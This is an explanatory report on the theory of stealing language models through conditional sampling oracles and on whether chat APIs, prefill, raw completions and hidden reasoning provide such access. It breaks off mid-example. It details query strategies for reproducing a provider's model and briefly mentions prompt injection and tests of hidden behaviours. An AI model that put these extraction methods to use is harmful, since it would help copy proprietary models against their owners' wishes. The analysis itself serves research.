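# Do commercial language model APIs give copiers a true conditional sampling oracle?

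## What a conditional sampling oracle is and how the stealing theorems use it

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their strongest language models on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to a model and get text back. The weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, stay private, but someone who collects enough of the model's answers can try to build a second model that behaves like it. Computer scientists call this model stealing. A common practical method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and people mostly find out whether it works by trying it.

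A few theorists have proved the stronger claim that copying must succeed, in a reasonable amount of time, for every model of a certain type. Their proofs require the model to have simple enough structure and the copier to have a conditional sampling oracle, which lets the copier pick any beginning of a text and receive the model's random continuation. Theorists use "oracle" to mean a black box that answers one kind of query perfectly. A commercial API looks a lot like a conditional sampling oracle, since a customer sends the start of a text and gets back the rest. How closely it matches depends on exactly what the proofs use.

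In this report, the provider is the company that serves a model through an API, and the copier is the party that tries to reproduce the model from its answers.

### A language model as a probability distribution

A language model reads and produces tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. The theory depends only on the probabilities that the neural network produces. For a vocabulary of O tokens and a fixed length T, the model is a probability distribution over all sequences of T tokens, which means that every possible sequence has a probability and the probabilities add up to 1.

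That list is too long to write down, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 sequences of length ten. Language models are usable because the probability of a sequence splits into steps. The probability of "the cat sat" is the probability of starting with "the", times the probability of "cat" after "the", times the probability of "sat" after "the cat". A model generates text in the same order. It computes probabilities for the next token, draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats.

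A sequence can be split at any point into a prefix h (a "history" in the papers) and a continuation f (a "future"). Pr[f | h] is the probability that the model continues with f after h.

Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) define the oracle in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*. The copier submits any prefix h of t tokens, and the oracle returns a continuation f of T − t tokens with probability exactly Pr[f | h], "independently of all other randomness." A copier that submits the same prefix a thousand times therefore gets a thousand independent draws from the same distribution.

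The prefix can be one that the model would never produce. If a prefix has probability zero, the usual rule for conditional probabilities involves dividing by zero, so Kakade and colleagues require the oracle to use one consistent set of answers for such prefixes. Actual language models don't have this problem because the softmax, the function that turns their internal scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero.

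A copy succeeds if it generates text efficiently and its distribution is close to the model's in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the distance is 0.01, the two probabilities of any event, such as the text containing a swear word or being a valid proof, differ by at most one percentage point. The copier doesn't have to recover the model's weights. A stealing guarantee is a theorem that a copier with a given kind of access can always produce such a copy, with a number of queries and a running time that grow only polynomially.

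This standard doesn't guarantee that a copy matches the model on prompts the model would rarely generate itself, because the distance is measured over whole texts generated from the beginning. If the model produces a certain opening once in a billion texts, a copy could continue that opening with nonsense and still be within 0.01 of the model.

### Rank

No copier could learn an arbitrary distribution over 10^47 sequences, whatever kind of access it had, so the theorems assume that the distribution has low rank. Low rank is easiest to see in a toy model with two tokens, a and b, and texts four tokens long. Each row below is a two-token prefix, and its entries are the probabilities of the four possible two-token continuations.

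| Prefix | then a a | then a b | then b a | then b b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a a | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| a b | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| b a | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The third row is the average of the first two. The fourth is three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second. A copier who knows the first two rows and these weights can therefore compute the whole table, which has rank 2.

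Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, say a distribution has rank S if every such table has rank at most S, wherever the text is cut. In the toy model, cutting after one token leaves a table with two rows, and cutting after three leaves one with two columns, so the whole distribution has rank 2. The tables for a realistic model have astronomically many rows and columns, but if S is small, each row is a combination of the same few rows. S numbers are therefore enough to describe how a prefix affects the distribution of what comes next.

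The standard example is the hidden Markov model, a much older kind of language model with S hidden internal states. At each step it emits a token, with probabilities that depend on the current state, and then moves at random to another state. A prefix affects the probabilities of future tokens only through what it reveals about the current state, so the rank is at most S. Kakade and colleagues note that the rank can be far less than S, because the definition of rank allows negative weights, which a mixture of hidden states can't have.

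The oracle lets the copier choose prefixes, which gives it a way around a computational barrier to learning from texts the model generates from scratch. Those texts contain enough information, but nobody knows how to extract it in a reasonable time. Low-rank models can encode the noisy parity problem, which researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm can solve from passive samples. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still takes the problem's difficulty as a standard assumption.

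### The two theorems

Kakade and colleagues began with a more powerful oracle than the one above. The copier names both a prefix and a continuation and receives the exact probability Pr[f | h]. They proved that a copier with this oracle and ordinary samples can efficiently learn every low-rank distribution over a two-token vocabulary. Their method builds on an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning simple automata. The copier keeps a short list of representative prefixes and a short list of test continuations, builds a provisional copy from them, and checks its predictions against fresh samples. Each failed prediction yields a new prefix and a new continuation that add a dimension to one of the tables. There is one table for each of T lengths, and a table of rank r has only r dimensions to find, so predictions can fail at most about rT times.

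Samples give noisier information than exact probabilities, and the noise can hide small differences between rows. Suppose the first two rows of the toy table differed by one part in a million. The table would still have rank 2, but a copier would need something like a trillion draws to detect the second dimension. Kakade and colleagues therefore added a condition for the sampling oracle, called fidelity. A distribution has fidelity Δ if, for each prefix length, at most 1/Δ representative prefixes suffice and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of a suitably rescaled version of the table is at least Δ. Roughly, fidelity measures how easily samples reveal the dimension that is hardest to detect. Their second theorem shows that a copier with the sampling oracle can produce a good copy in time polynomial in the rank, the length, the vocabulary size, the desired accuracy and 1/Δ.

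That covers many cases, including the noisy parity models that defeat passive learning. It doesn't cover some hidden Markov models, whose exponentially small fidelity makes 1/Δ exponentially large. The paper reports no evidence that those models are harder to copy, and it poses the general case as an open problem.

Liu and Moitra solved this problem with a theorem that has no fidelity condition. For any rank-S distribution and any target accuracy η between 0 and 1, their algorithm's query count and running time are polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, it outputs a description of a distribution within η of the original in total variation distance. The copier can then generate text from this description without querying the oracle again. In the proof, the algorithm picks a small set of representative prefixes for each prefix length, such that the row of almost any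 prefix the model would write is approximately a combination of the representatives' rows, with weights of limited size. When the copy generates text, it corrects its weights after every token, which keeps errors from compounding over the length of the text.

"Polynomial" describes only how the required resources grow. An algorithm can satisfy the theorem and still exceed any real budget if the polynomial has large exponents.

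### Where the algorithm calls the oracle

Only the steps where the algorithm makes queries matter here, because those are the steps an API might not support. There are three such steps, each building on the one before.

The copier first estimates how likely each token is after a prefix h by submitting h many times and counting the first token of each continuation. If 3,100 out of 10,000 continuations begin with "the", the estimated probability of "the" is 0.31, which is typically off by about half a percentage point. The proof uses a standard bound on this error, which assumes that the draws are independent.

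The sampling oracle never reports the probability of a whole continuation f after h, but the copier can estimate it by multiplying next-token estimates. It tallies the sampled next tokens after h to estimate the probability of the first token of f, then appends that token and tallies again for the second, and so on to the end of f. The product of these estimates is an estimate of the probability of f. A continuation of 200 tokens takes 200 separate tallies, each at a different prefix. The copier can therefore use a sampling oracle to approximate one that reports probabilities directly.

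If the copier tallied the same prefix twice, it would get two slightly different answers, and its probabilities would no longer fit a single distribution. Liu and Moitra's algorithm therefore tallies each prefix once, stores the result and reuses it whenever the prefix recurs. It also adjusts the estimates slightly so that all are above zero. The copier's numbers then agree exactly with one distribution, which is very close to the model's but not identical, and the rest of the algorithm uses that distribution in place of the model's.

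The copier uses the last, unusual kind of query to find out which rows of the giant table are combinations of which others. It draws continuations after each of several prefixes, pools them, and computes the probability of every pooled continuation under every prefix. Comparing the samples themselves wouldn't work, because long continuations almost never repeat. A thousand samples after one prefix and a thousand after another would have no continuation in common even if the two rows were identical.

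Say the pool in the toy model contains "a a" and "b b", with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1 after the prefix "a a", 0.2 and 0.5 after "b b", and 0.4 and 0.3 after "a b". The only weights that combine the first two pairs into the third are one half and one half, and these weights are correct for the whole "a b" row. Longer texts need a larger pool, though its size remains polynomial, and the copier divides each continuation's probability by its average over the prefixes so that common continuations don't outweigh the rest.

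For example, one prefix might be the opening of a lentil soup recipe, and another the opening of a letter from a tax office. The model continues the recipe with "until the onions soften, then add the cumin." To find the probability of those words as a continuation of the tax letter, the copier has to submit the letter followed by "until", then the letter followed by "until the", and so on, one word at a time. The model would almost never produce these combined strings, so a copier who could only submit naturally occurring prefixes could not fill in that part of the table.

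Odd prefixes can also enter through the way the algorithm builds its list of representative prefixes, one length at a time. To go from length t to length t + 1, it gathers a batch of prefixes that the model generated and adds every one-token extension of its current representatives, including the absurd ones. From this collection it picks at most S prefixes, such that every other prefix's row is approximately a combination of their rows with weights no larger than 2. (Large weights would magnify the estimation noise.) An absurd extension can be picked, and its own extensions then go into the next round. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) points out that after T rounds, the algorithm may be querying certain strings with a probability exponentially larger than the model's own probability of generating them.

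A cleverer algorithm might work with less unusual prefixes. Golowich and colleagues have one that does, though for a different class of models and a different oracle. Each of its queries joins a piece of one ordinary sample to a piece of another, with an arbitrary token at the end of each piece. No one would expect to see even these spliced strings in ordinary use. For discrete distributions in general, *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (2026) characterizes which restricted families of conditional queries make learning possible and how many samples they require. Liu and Moitra's theorem assumes that any prefix can be queried.

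### How errors add up

All of the copier's numbers are estimates, and their small errors can accumulate over the T tokens of a text. If the errors add, the total grows linearly with T, but if they multiply, it can grow exponentially.

Errors would multiply if the copier generated text in the obvious way. The copy tracks its current prefix as a weighted combination of representative prefixes, and after each token it has to convert those weights into weights on representative prefixes one token longer. Each conversion is slightly wrong, and the next one starts from the wrong weights. Even if the error only doubled at each token, it would grow by a factor of about 10^15 over fifty tokens. Forcing the weights back into a sensible range after each step may not help, because under the usual notions of distance that correction can itself double the error.

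Liu and Moitra avoid this by measuring distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts draws from another. Moving a distribution from outside a convex set to the nearest point in the set, as measured by this divergence, never moves it farther from any distribution in the set. The true distribution is approximately in the set, so the correction can't increase the error by much, even though the copier doesn't know the true distribution. Each token then adds a small error without magnifying the earlier ones. The copy has to solve an optimization problem for every token it writes, which takes computation but no queries.

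Errors in the estimates themselves are simpler to bound. If the estimated next-token distribution is within ε/T of the true one after every possible prefix, then the estimated distribution over whole continuations is within ε of the true one after every prefix. Liu and Moitra prove this by working backward from the end of the text. The gap is at most ε/T at the last token, and each earlier token adds at most another ε/T.

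The theorem therefore tolerates very small errors in both the copier's tallies and the oracle's probabilities. For texts of 1,000 tokens and a final distance of 0.05, each next-token distribution has to be accurate to within 0.00005. An error of one percentage point per token gives a bound of 10 for the whole text, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1.

The requirement to cover "every possible prefix" is also stricter than it looks. A passive learner with n samples can ignore a deviation much smaller than 1/n, since its data would almost certainly have been the same without it. Golowich and colleagues explain why this reasoning fails for a learner who makes queries. An oracle could be nearly perfect on ordinary text and very inaccurate on strings that almost never occur, such as the recipe spliced onto the tax letter.

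### A checklist for APIs

The theorems, then, ask five things of an API.

1. Any prefix. The copier can submit any sequence of tokens, spliced and absurd ones included, and the model continues from exactly that point.
2. Independent draws. Each repetition of a query brings a fresh continuation with the model's exact conditional probabilities. If an API stored its first answer and returned it 10,000 times, the copier would have one draw, and the tally would be worthless.
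3. One fixed distribution. The copier multiplies estimates from thousands of different prefixes, gathered at different times, and the product means something only if all of them describe the same model. This needn't be the model as it came out of training. If the provider alters every answer according to one unchanging rule, the copier faces a new distribution, and the theorem applies to that one if it too has low rank.
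4. Known tokens. The copier knows the vocabulary, can append any single token to a prefix, and can tell where the first token of an answer ends.
5. An affordable number of queries. The theorems supply a polynomial, and the copier has to be able to pay for it and to send that many requests.

An approximate version of each item may be enough, within the error allowance above. If an API falls short on the fifth item, the algorithm is still correct but doesn't finish, whereas if it falls short on the first, the copier loses queries that it may have no way to replace.

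Low rank isn't on the list because it is a property of the model, which a provider can't grant or withhold through API access rules. Present-day language models don't appear to have it, and Golowich and colleagues report that experiments easily confirm this. For any reasonable number n of prefixes sampled from a modern model, the distributions over what follows them hardly overlap. The plausible continuations of the soup recipe and the tax letter, for example, have essentially nothing in common. Rows that never share a nonzero entry can't be combinations of one another, so n prefixes give a table of rank about n. The theorem of Liu and Moitra still holds for such a model, but S is so large that a polynomial in S is too large to be useful to the copier. Modern models do seem to have approximately low rank in the logarithms of their next-token probabilities, but the guarantee that Golowich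 and colleagues prove for that structure requires a logit oracle, which returns the log probability of every possible next token, while the sampling oracle returns a single random draw.

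## Choosing the prefix through raw completions, chat templates and prefill

The first item on the checklist is that the copier can submit any sequence of tokens and have the model continue from its end. Every language model can do this, since it generates text by continuing a sequence of tokens, but APIs differ in how much of that sequence they let the caller write.

Suppose an assistant's answer to the prompt "Give me a recipe for lentil soup." begins "Fry the onions in the oil until", and a copier wants to know what the assistant writes next. How closely the copier can reproduce that prompt and opening depends on what the provider's software adds around the caller's text before the model reads it.

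### What the model reads

A raw completion endpoint continues whatever text the caller sends, without wrapping it in a chat format. If a copier sends "Fry the onions in the oil until", the provider's software converts the words to tokens, and the network's only input is those tokens and the ones it has generated so far.

According to OpenAI's reference, its Completions endpoint accepts a prompt as either text or a list of token numbers. If callers send no prompt, the endpoint supplies the marker that separated documents in the training data, and the model writes as if starting a new document. The stealing algorithms need both texts that the model generates from scratch and continuations of prefixes that the copier chose.

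This kind of endpoint suits base models, which have learned only to predict text. According to OpenAI's *davinci-002* page, the company's base models were not trained to follow instructions. Such a model treats a question as the start of a document and may well continue it with more questions, as in an exam paper.

A chat endpoint takes a list of messages instead of a string. Each message has a role, such as system, user or assistant, and the provider's software joins the messages with a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where each turn begins and ends. For the soup request, the network reads these pieces in order:

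1. a system turn with general instructions, to which the provider may add text of its own
2. a marker that opens the user's turn
3. "Give me a recipe for lentil soup."
4. a marker that ends the turn
5. a marker that opens the assistant's turn

The next token is the first token of the reply, so the copier can't make the reply start with "Fry the onions in the oil until". If it sends those words as the user's message, the network's input is an unfinished sentence from a user followed by an end-of-turn marker. The reply will probably be an explanation of how long onions take or a question about what the user meant.

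The markers in a chat template determine whose turn the model writes. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well auditing methods uncover hidden behaviors in language models, includes a tool that ends the input with the user's marker, so the model writes a message as the user. An ordinary chat endpoint always ends the input with the assistant's marker, so callers can sample only the assistant's side of the conversation.

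Assistant prefill lets the caller of a chat endpoint write the start of the assistant's message. The software doesn't add an end-of-turn marker to close that message. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explained that the model's response continues from where the assistant message leaves off. The network reads the five pieces above and then "Fry the onions in the oil until", and the next token it writes is the one the copier wanted to see.

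In the table, x stands for the user's prompt and y for a partial reply.

| Interface | What the model reads before it writes | Pairs (x, y) the caller can query |
|---|---|---|
| Raw completions | The caller's string | All pairs, if the endpoint accepts the template's markers, plus any text outside the template |
| Chat | The template filled with x, up to the marker that opens the assistant's turn | Any x, with y empty |
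| Chat with prefill | The same, followed by y | Any x and any y |

A raw endpoint can imitate a chat endpoint, with or without prefill, because a copier who knows the template can type it out, markers included, and add as much of the reply as it likes. Some strings will be unlike the conversations used in the model's chat training. LM Studio's *Completions (Legacy)*, a documentation page for software that runs models on a user's own computer, warns that chat-tuned models may produce unexpected tokens on such an endpoint and recommends base models. That advice suits developers who want sensible text, but a copier only needs the tokens to come from the model's actual distribution.

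### Which distribution the copier is copying

W(x) is the token sequence that the chat template produces from the prompt x, ending with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The network defines a probability P(f | s) of continuing any sequence s with f. A raw completions endpoint samples from P(f | s) for any s the caller chooses. A chat endpoint samples from P(f | W(x)). With prefill, the caller also supplies y, the start of the assistant's reply, and the endpoint samples from P(f | W(x) y).

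A copier might want the model's distribution over text in general, starting from the document separator. A raw completions endpoint is an oracle for this distribution, apart from sampling settings and length limits. A chat endpoint gives no direct access to it, because the model's input always begins with the chat template.

Most copiers presumably want to copy the assistant instead. For a fixed prompt x, the assistant's replies are token sequences with their own distribution, so the theorems can apply to that distribution. The conditional sampling oracle would take a partial reply y and return the rest of the reply, f, with probability P(f | W(x) y). Prefill does exactly that. Without prefill, the copier can only sample passively, by collecting whole replies to x, and the stealing guarantee doesn't cover passive sampling.

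The argument extends from one prompt to many because the copier can supply the prompts itself. It can keep a list of prompts, pick from it at random, and treat each prompt and its reply as a single text. If the algorithm's prefix ends partway through a prompt, the copier picks a prompt from the list that begins with that prefix and requests a reply to it. If the prefix is a complete prompt, an ordinary chat request is enough. The copier needs prefill only when the prefix ends inside the reply.

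Longer conversations work the same way. Chat APIs generally let the caller supply the conversation history, including assistant messages the model never wrote, so the copier can invent every earlier turn. It can choose the prefix freely up to the last turn boundary, but the theorems require free choice up to any token.

The lack of prefill matters more for longer replies. When the reply is a single yes-or-no token, a chat endpoint already allows every possible prefix. A 500-token reply can be cut in 499 places, and a chat endpoint without prefill can't continue from any of them. Liu and Moitra's token-by-token tallies would stop after the first token on such an endpoint, because the second tally needs a prefix that ends inside the reply.

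### Asking the model to continue a text

A copier without prefill can still put the partial reply into the prompt and ask the model to continue it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* similarly recommends that developers who used prefill to resume interrupted answers instead quote the end of the previous response in a user message and add "Continue from where you left off." This probably works well enough for most applications.

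Putting the text in a user's request is a different query from prefilling it, however, because prefill presents the text as the assistant's own words. A model's predictions depend on what kind of document the preceding tokens suggest and who seems to be writing it. If the assistant's own reply begins "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which", the most likely next words describe Sydney, because the writer has already made the mistake. If a user quotes the same words and asks for a continuation, the assistant may well point out that the capital is Canberra. It may also open with "Here's the rest:", repeat the last few words, tidy up the style, or finish with an offer to write more.

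There is an exact way to state what goes wrong. Kakade and colleagues give a rule that any valid set of answers must obey. For every prefix h, token o and continuation f,

Pr[of | h] = Pr[o | h] × Pr[f | ho].

In words, the chance of writing o and then f after h must equal the chance of writing o after h, times the chance of writing f once o is part of the prefix. Prefill obeys this rule automatically because the network generates text by choosing o, adding it to the prefix, and then choosing f. With "continue this text" requests, the left-hand side comes from a single reply in which the model writes o and then f, while the right-hand side involves a second request that quotes o as the last word of the user's text. The two sides need not agree, and if they don't, the answers aren't conditional probabilities of any single distribution.

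A copier can fix this by requesting one token at a time. It quotes the text, takes one token of the reply, adds that token to the quoted text and asks again. Multiplying the probabilities of these one-token replies gives a proper distribution over texts, and the copier has a true conditional sampling oracle for that distribution. If the distribution has low rank, the stealing guarantee applies.

The copier gets the wrong distribution, that of an assistant that is interrupted after every token and asked afresh to continue a quotation. Suppose this assistant opens 1% of its replies with a remark like "Sure, here's the rest". Each token then has a 1% chance of being the start of such a remark, and only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-token text avoids it. That 1% is also 200 times the error allowance of 0.00005 per token worked out earlier for texts of this length.

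A somewhat better request is "Give me a recipe for lentil soup, and begin your reply with the words 'Fry the onions in the oil until'." If the model complies, the words are in the right place, in an open assistant turn with no marker after them. But the request changes the prompt, and changes it differently for each partial reply the copier tests, so the answers still aren't guaranteed to be consistent with each other. The model is also likely not to comply when given the spliced and absurd openings that the algorithm requires.

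### Putting the partial reply in an earlier turn

The other common workaround is to put the prefix in an invented assistant message earlier in the conversation. From the Claude 4.6 models on, Anthropic's API rejects an assistant message at the end of a conversation but accepts one anywhere earlier. The copier can therefore send the soup request, then an assistant message that reads "Fry the onions in the oil until", then a user message that reads "Go on."

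After the word "until", the network's input now has an end-of-turn marker, the marker that opens a user's turn, "Go on.", another end-of-turn marker and the marker that opens a new assistant's turn. All of these affect the prediction. The first marker makes the fragment a finished message that stops mid-sentence. The last marker starts a new message, which tends to begin as messages usually do, perhaps with an apology for the interruption or with the recipe from the top. The theorem requires the probabilities immediately after "until".

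Some software makes the substitution without the caller asking. Since April 2026, Agno, a framework for building AI agents, has added a user message whenever a conversation ends with an assistant message and the Claude model doesn't support prefill (*Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, 2026). This keeps applications running, but a copier who overlooked the change would collect draws from the wrong distribution without seeing an error.

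The model may also notice that it didn't write the invented turns. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with transcripts of misbehaving assistants. Asked afterwards whether the assistant messages were its own, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 88% of the tampered transcripts, although the experiment couldn't measure how often it would wrongly deny writing its own messages. Such awareness doesn't harm a copier with true prefill, because whatever the network computes after W(x) y is by definition the conditional probability that the theorem requires, even if the awareness changes it.

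### What choosing the prefix is worth

Kakade and colleagues use the noisy parity problem to show how much a copier gains by choosing prefixes. Suppose a model writes strings of 101 bits. The first 100 are fair coin flips. The last is a check bit, which should be 1 if a secret subset of the first 100 contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, but the model writes the wrong check bit with probability 10%. To copy this model, one has to find the secret subset.

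For prefixes of the same length, the model's probabilities depend only on whether the secret positions so far contain an odd or even number of ones, so the probability table has at most two different rows for each length. Kakade and colleagues put the model's fidelity at (1 − 2α)²/2, where α is the noise rate. At 10% noise, the fidelity is 0.32.

A copier with the oracle can find the subset one position at a time. To test position 37, it submits 100 bits, all zero except for a 1 at position 37, and the oracle returns a check bit. The correct check bit is 1 if position 37 belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise. The returned bit is correct nine times out of ten, so the copier repeats the query and takes the majority.

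Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely an average is to stray far from its expected value. Here it implies that the chance that a majority of n answers is wrong is at most exp(−0.32n). To keep the chance of any mistake across all 100 positions to 1%, we can allow each position a 0.01% chance of error. The bound guarantees this with 29 queries per position, or 2,900 in all, but it is loose, and an exact calculation shows that 13 queries per position are enough.

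If the copier couldn't choose the prefix, it would receive only complete 101-bit texts. It could still use rejection sampling, which means keeping the texts that begin with the prefix it wants and discarding the rest. The kept texts have exactly the right conditional distribution, but only a fraction Pr(h) of all texts begin with the prefix h, so each draw takes 1/Pr(h) texts on average. Every 100-bit prefix has probability 2^−100, so a single draw takes about 10^30 texts, or 40 trillion years at a billion texts per second.

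At this size, a passive copier can do much better than waiting. It can take 100 texts, assume that none of their check bits is wrong, and solve the resulting 100 linear equations for the subset. The assumption holds about once in 38,000 tries, and some batches also fail because their equations are redundant. But a computer that tries many batches and checks each candidate subset against fresh texts will find the answer quickly.

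The trick stops working as the number of bits grows. With 1,000 bits, all the check bits in a batch are correct about once in 10^46 tries, while a copier who chooses prefixes needs 36 queries per position, or 36,000 in total. Researchers know faster passive algorithms, but their running time still grows almost exponentially with the number of bits. They call noisy parity hard because of this growth, whereas a 100-bit example shows only how much work rejection sampling takes.

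The same applies to a chat endpoint without prefill. To see what follows a partial reply y, the copier has to request replies to x until one begins with y, which takes 1/P(y | W(x)) replies on average. Short, likely openings take few replies. If y is three tokens long and each token had an even chance of coming next, one reply in eight begins with y. With 20 such tokens, about one in a million does, and a tally of 10,000 draws after that opening would take some 10 billion replies. The spliced prefixes that the algorithm needs take even more, because a single token with a probability of one in a million multiplies the number of replies by a million.

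### How far the parity example reaches

A chat copier still chooses the user's prompt, which weakens the example considerably. If the user writes the 100 bits and the assistant answers with the check bit, the copier can send the same 2,900 queries as ordinary chat requests, with one bit set to 1 in each prompt, and recover the secret subset as easily as before. The barrier exists only if the assistant writes the 100 bits in its reply.

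Even then, a copier can try putting the prefix in the prompt, by sending 100 bits it chose and asking the assistant what check bit it would have written after them. Whether this works depends on the model, because a network may compute the right check bit after bits in its own reply but not after bits that a user quotes. No theorem guarantees that the two answers match.

The example is also a worst case, and it doesn't show that any commercial assistant's replies contain a hidden parity. Distillation needs only whole replies to chosen prompts. So losing prefill removes the guarantee for replies longer than one token, but it may do little to stop a copier who never relied on that guarantee.

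### How OpenAI retired raw completions

For years, OpenAI offered nearly the access that the theorems describe. Its Completions API, opened in June 2020, let users prompt its models with free-form text. OpenAI added a chat API in March 2023, and in July 2023 it reported that chat accounted for 97% of its GPT usage through the API. It labeled the Completions API "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models publicly there.

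The company gave several reasons. It had found that structured prompts often produce better results and that chat could handle most of what people had used completions for. Separate messages also lower the risk of prompt injection, an attack in which text from a user or a web page is written to look like the developer's instructions. In a raw prompt, instructions and pasted material form one continuous string, and only their wording distinguishes them. OpenAI also wanted to make better use of the computing capacity tied up in running many old models.

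Three models stayed on the endpoint: the base models babbage-002 and davinci-002, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was trained to follow instructions. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on September 26, 2025 that it would shut down all three on September 28, 2026, citing declining usage. By then, the endpoint had gone two years without a new model. OpenAI also scheduled versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with "completions" in their names for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

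The shutdowns appear to have gone ahead on time. endoflife.date, a community site that tracks when software products lose support, lists babbage-002 and davinci-002 as ended on September 28, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo as ended on October 23. By mid-November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included any of the completion models. The API reference still had an entry for the endpoint, OpenAI's *Completions*, in October 2026, but current models don't use it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* marks it as "Not supported".

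### How Anthropic withdrew prefill

Anthropic also had a raw interface, called Text Completions. The company declared it a legacy API and warned that future models would not be compatible with it. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library, released on August 20, 2026, removed Text Completions, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*.

Prefill was the more important feature for a copier interested in the assistant, and Anthropic long promoted it. Its guide called prefill a "unique ability" and a powerful technique for tasks such as forcing a reply into a particular format, skipping introductions and keeping a model in character. A later version added that prefill worked only with extended thinking switched off, since reasoning before answering is hard to combine with a reply that the caller has already begun.

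Anthropic withdrew prefill with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026 according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The API now returns an error when a request to the Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview or later models, including the Fable models, ends with a partial assistant message. The same rule applies on other companies' platforms. Databricks customer cormierjohn sent such a request to Claude Opus 4.7 on Databricks and received the message "The conversation must end with a user message" (*FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*).

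Anthropic's stated reason is that its models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most tasks that once used prefill no longer need it. This is plausible for formats and introductions. A developer who wants a reply in a certain format can ask for it, or use structured outputs, a feature that holds the reply to a fixed schema. Anthropic also lists avoiding unnecessary refusals as a past use of prefill.

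The stated reason applies less well to copying. A model that follows instructions well can give a developer a sensible ending to an interrupted answer, but a copier wants the exact probabilities after an arbitrary fragment. Better instruction-following doesn't make a quoted fragment work more like a true prefix. It may even make it work less like one, because a model that attends more closely to the user's request could be more likely to treat the quotation as a task.

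Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's guide mentions copying. The changes removed the access that the stealing theorems need, but judging by the companies' public explanations, this was a side effect of product decisions about chat, reliability and cost.

### Where callers can still choose the prefix

Claude Haiku 4.5, which predates the change, is an exception among Anthropic's models. Anthropic's prompting guide still covers it alongside the newest models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a paper on making safety tests look more like real use, found that Haiku 4.5 was the only one of its target models that supported a partial prefill. The other targets were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

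The same division affected a second group's study, *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which tested whether models stop reasoning when told to. One of its tests began the model's reply with "The answer is" and let the model finish. That test left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview because the researchers couldn't verify that either endpoint would continue an unfinished assistant message. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they used a DeepSeek interface that continues a given prefix, and collected 5,687 replies. They ran three Qwen models on their own machines, where no provider decides how the input ends.

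Some companies that host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also still offer raw completions. Decart's *Create completion* documents such an endpoint, using a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 as its example. It recommends the endpoint for older prompt-based programs and benchmark software, but recommends chat for new applications. LM Studio also keeps the endpoint and notes that OpenAI no longer supports it.

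These endpoints come closest to meeting the theorems' first requirement, but they are of little use for copying an open-weight model, because a copier who can download the weights already has a perfect copy without making any queries. Raw access would matter if a company had fine-tuned an open-weight model and kept the new weights private. A copier could then start from the public weights and query the endpoint with any prefix to learn only what the fine-tuning had changed.

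## Hidden reasoning before the visible answer

Even if Anthropic brought prefill back for its newest models, a copier wouldn't have a conditional sampling oracle for their answers. These models generate hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and the provider doesn't show it in full. Prefill would let the copier choose how the answer starts, but the rest of the answer also depends on the reasoning, which the server would sample without taking that start into account.

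### Two random draws per answer

A reasoning model asked for a lentil soup recipe might first write a few hundred tokens comparing an Indian soup with a French one, settle on the Indian one, and then write the recipe. Given the same request again, it might settle on the French soup. The reasoning text from a single run is called a reasoning trace.

Let x be the prompt, r the trace and y the whole visible answer. The network draws r with probability p(r | x) and then draws y with probability p(y | x, r). The caller sees only y, whose distribution is

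p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r), summed over all possible traces r.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. They distinguish this distribution from the one the same network produces when it answers without reasoning.

An ordinary request still returns a fair sample from p(y | x), because the server samples a trace, samples an answer conditioned on it, and withholds the trace. This is enough for a copier who needs only whole answers to prompts it chooses, since the prompt comes before the trace and the network takes it into account when reasoning. Choosing the first words of the answer is a problem, because they come after the trace.

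### Why the reasoning has to match the opening

Suppose the soup request has only two possible traces, and they are equally likely. After the trace that plans an Indian soup, the recipe begins with "Toast" with probability 0.9, and the next word is then "cumin" with probability 0.8. After the trace that plans a French soup, those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, since a French recipe that begins with "Toast" is more likely to go on to bread. The copier wants to know how likely "cumin" is after "Toast". In 1,000 ordinary replies, the expected counts are:

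| Hidden reasoning | Replies | Begin with "Toast" | Begin with "Toast cumin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian soup | 500 | 450 | 360 |
| French soup | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 370 |

Of the 500 replies that begin with "Toast", 370 continue with "cumin", so the true conditional probability is 0.74.

With prefill, the server would draw a fresh trace from the prompt alone, put "Toast" after it and have the network continue. Half of these traces would contain a plan for a French soup, although only a tenth of the real replies that begin with "Toast" come from such traces. The chance of "cumin" would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

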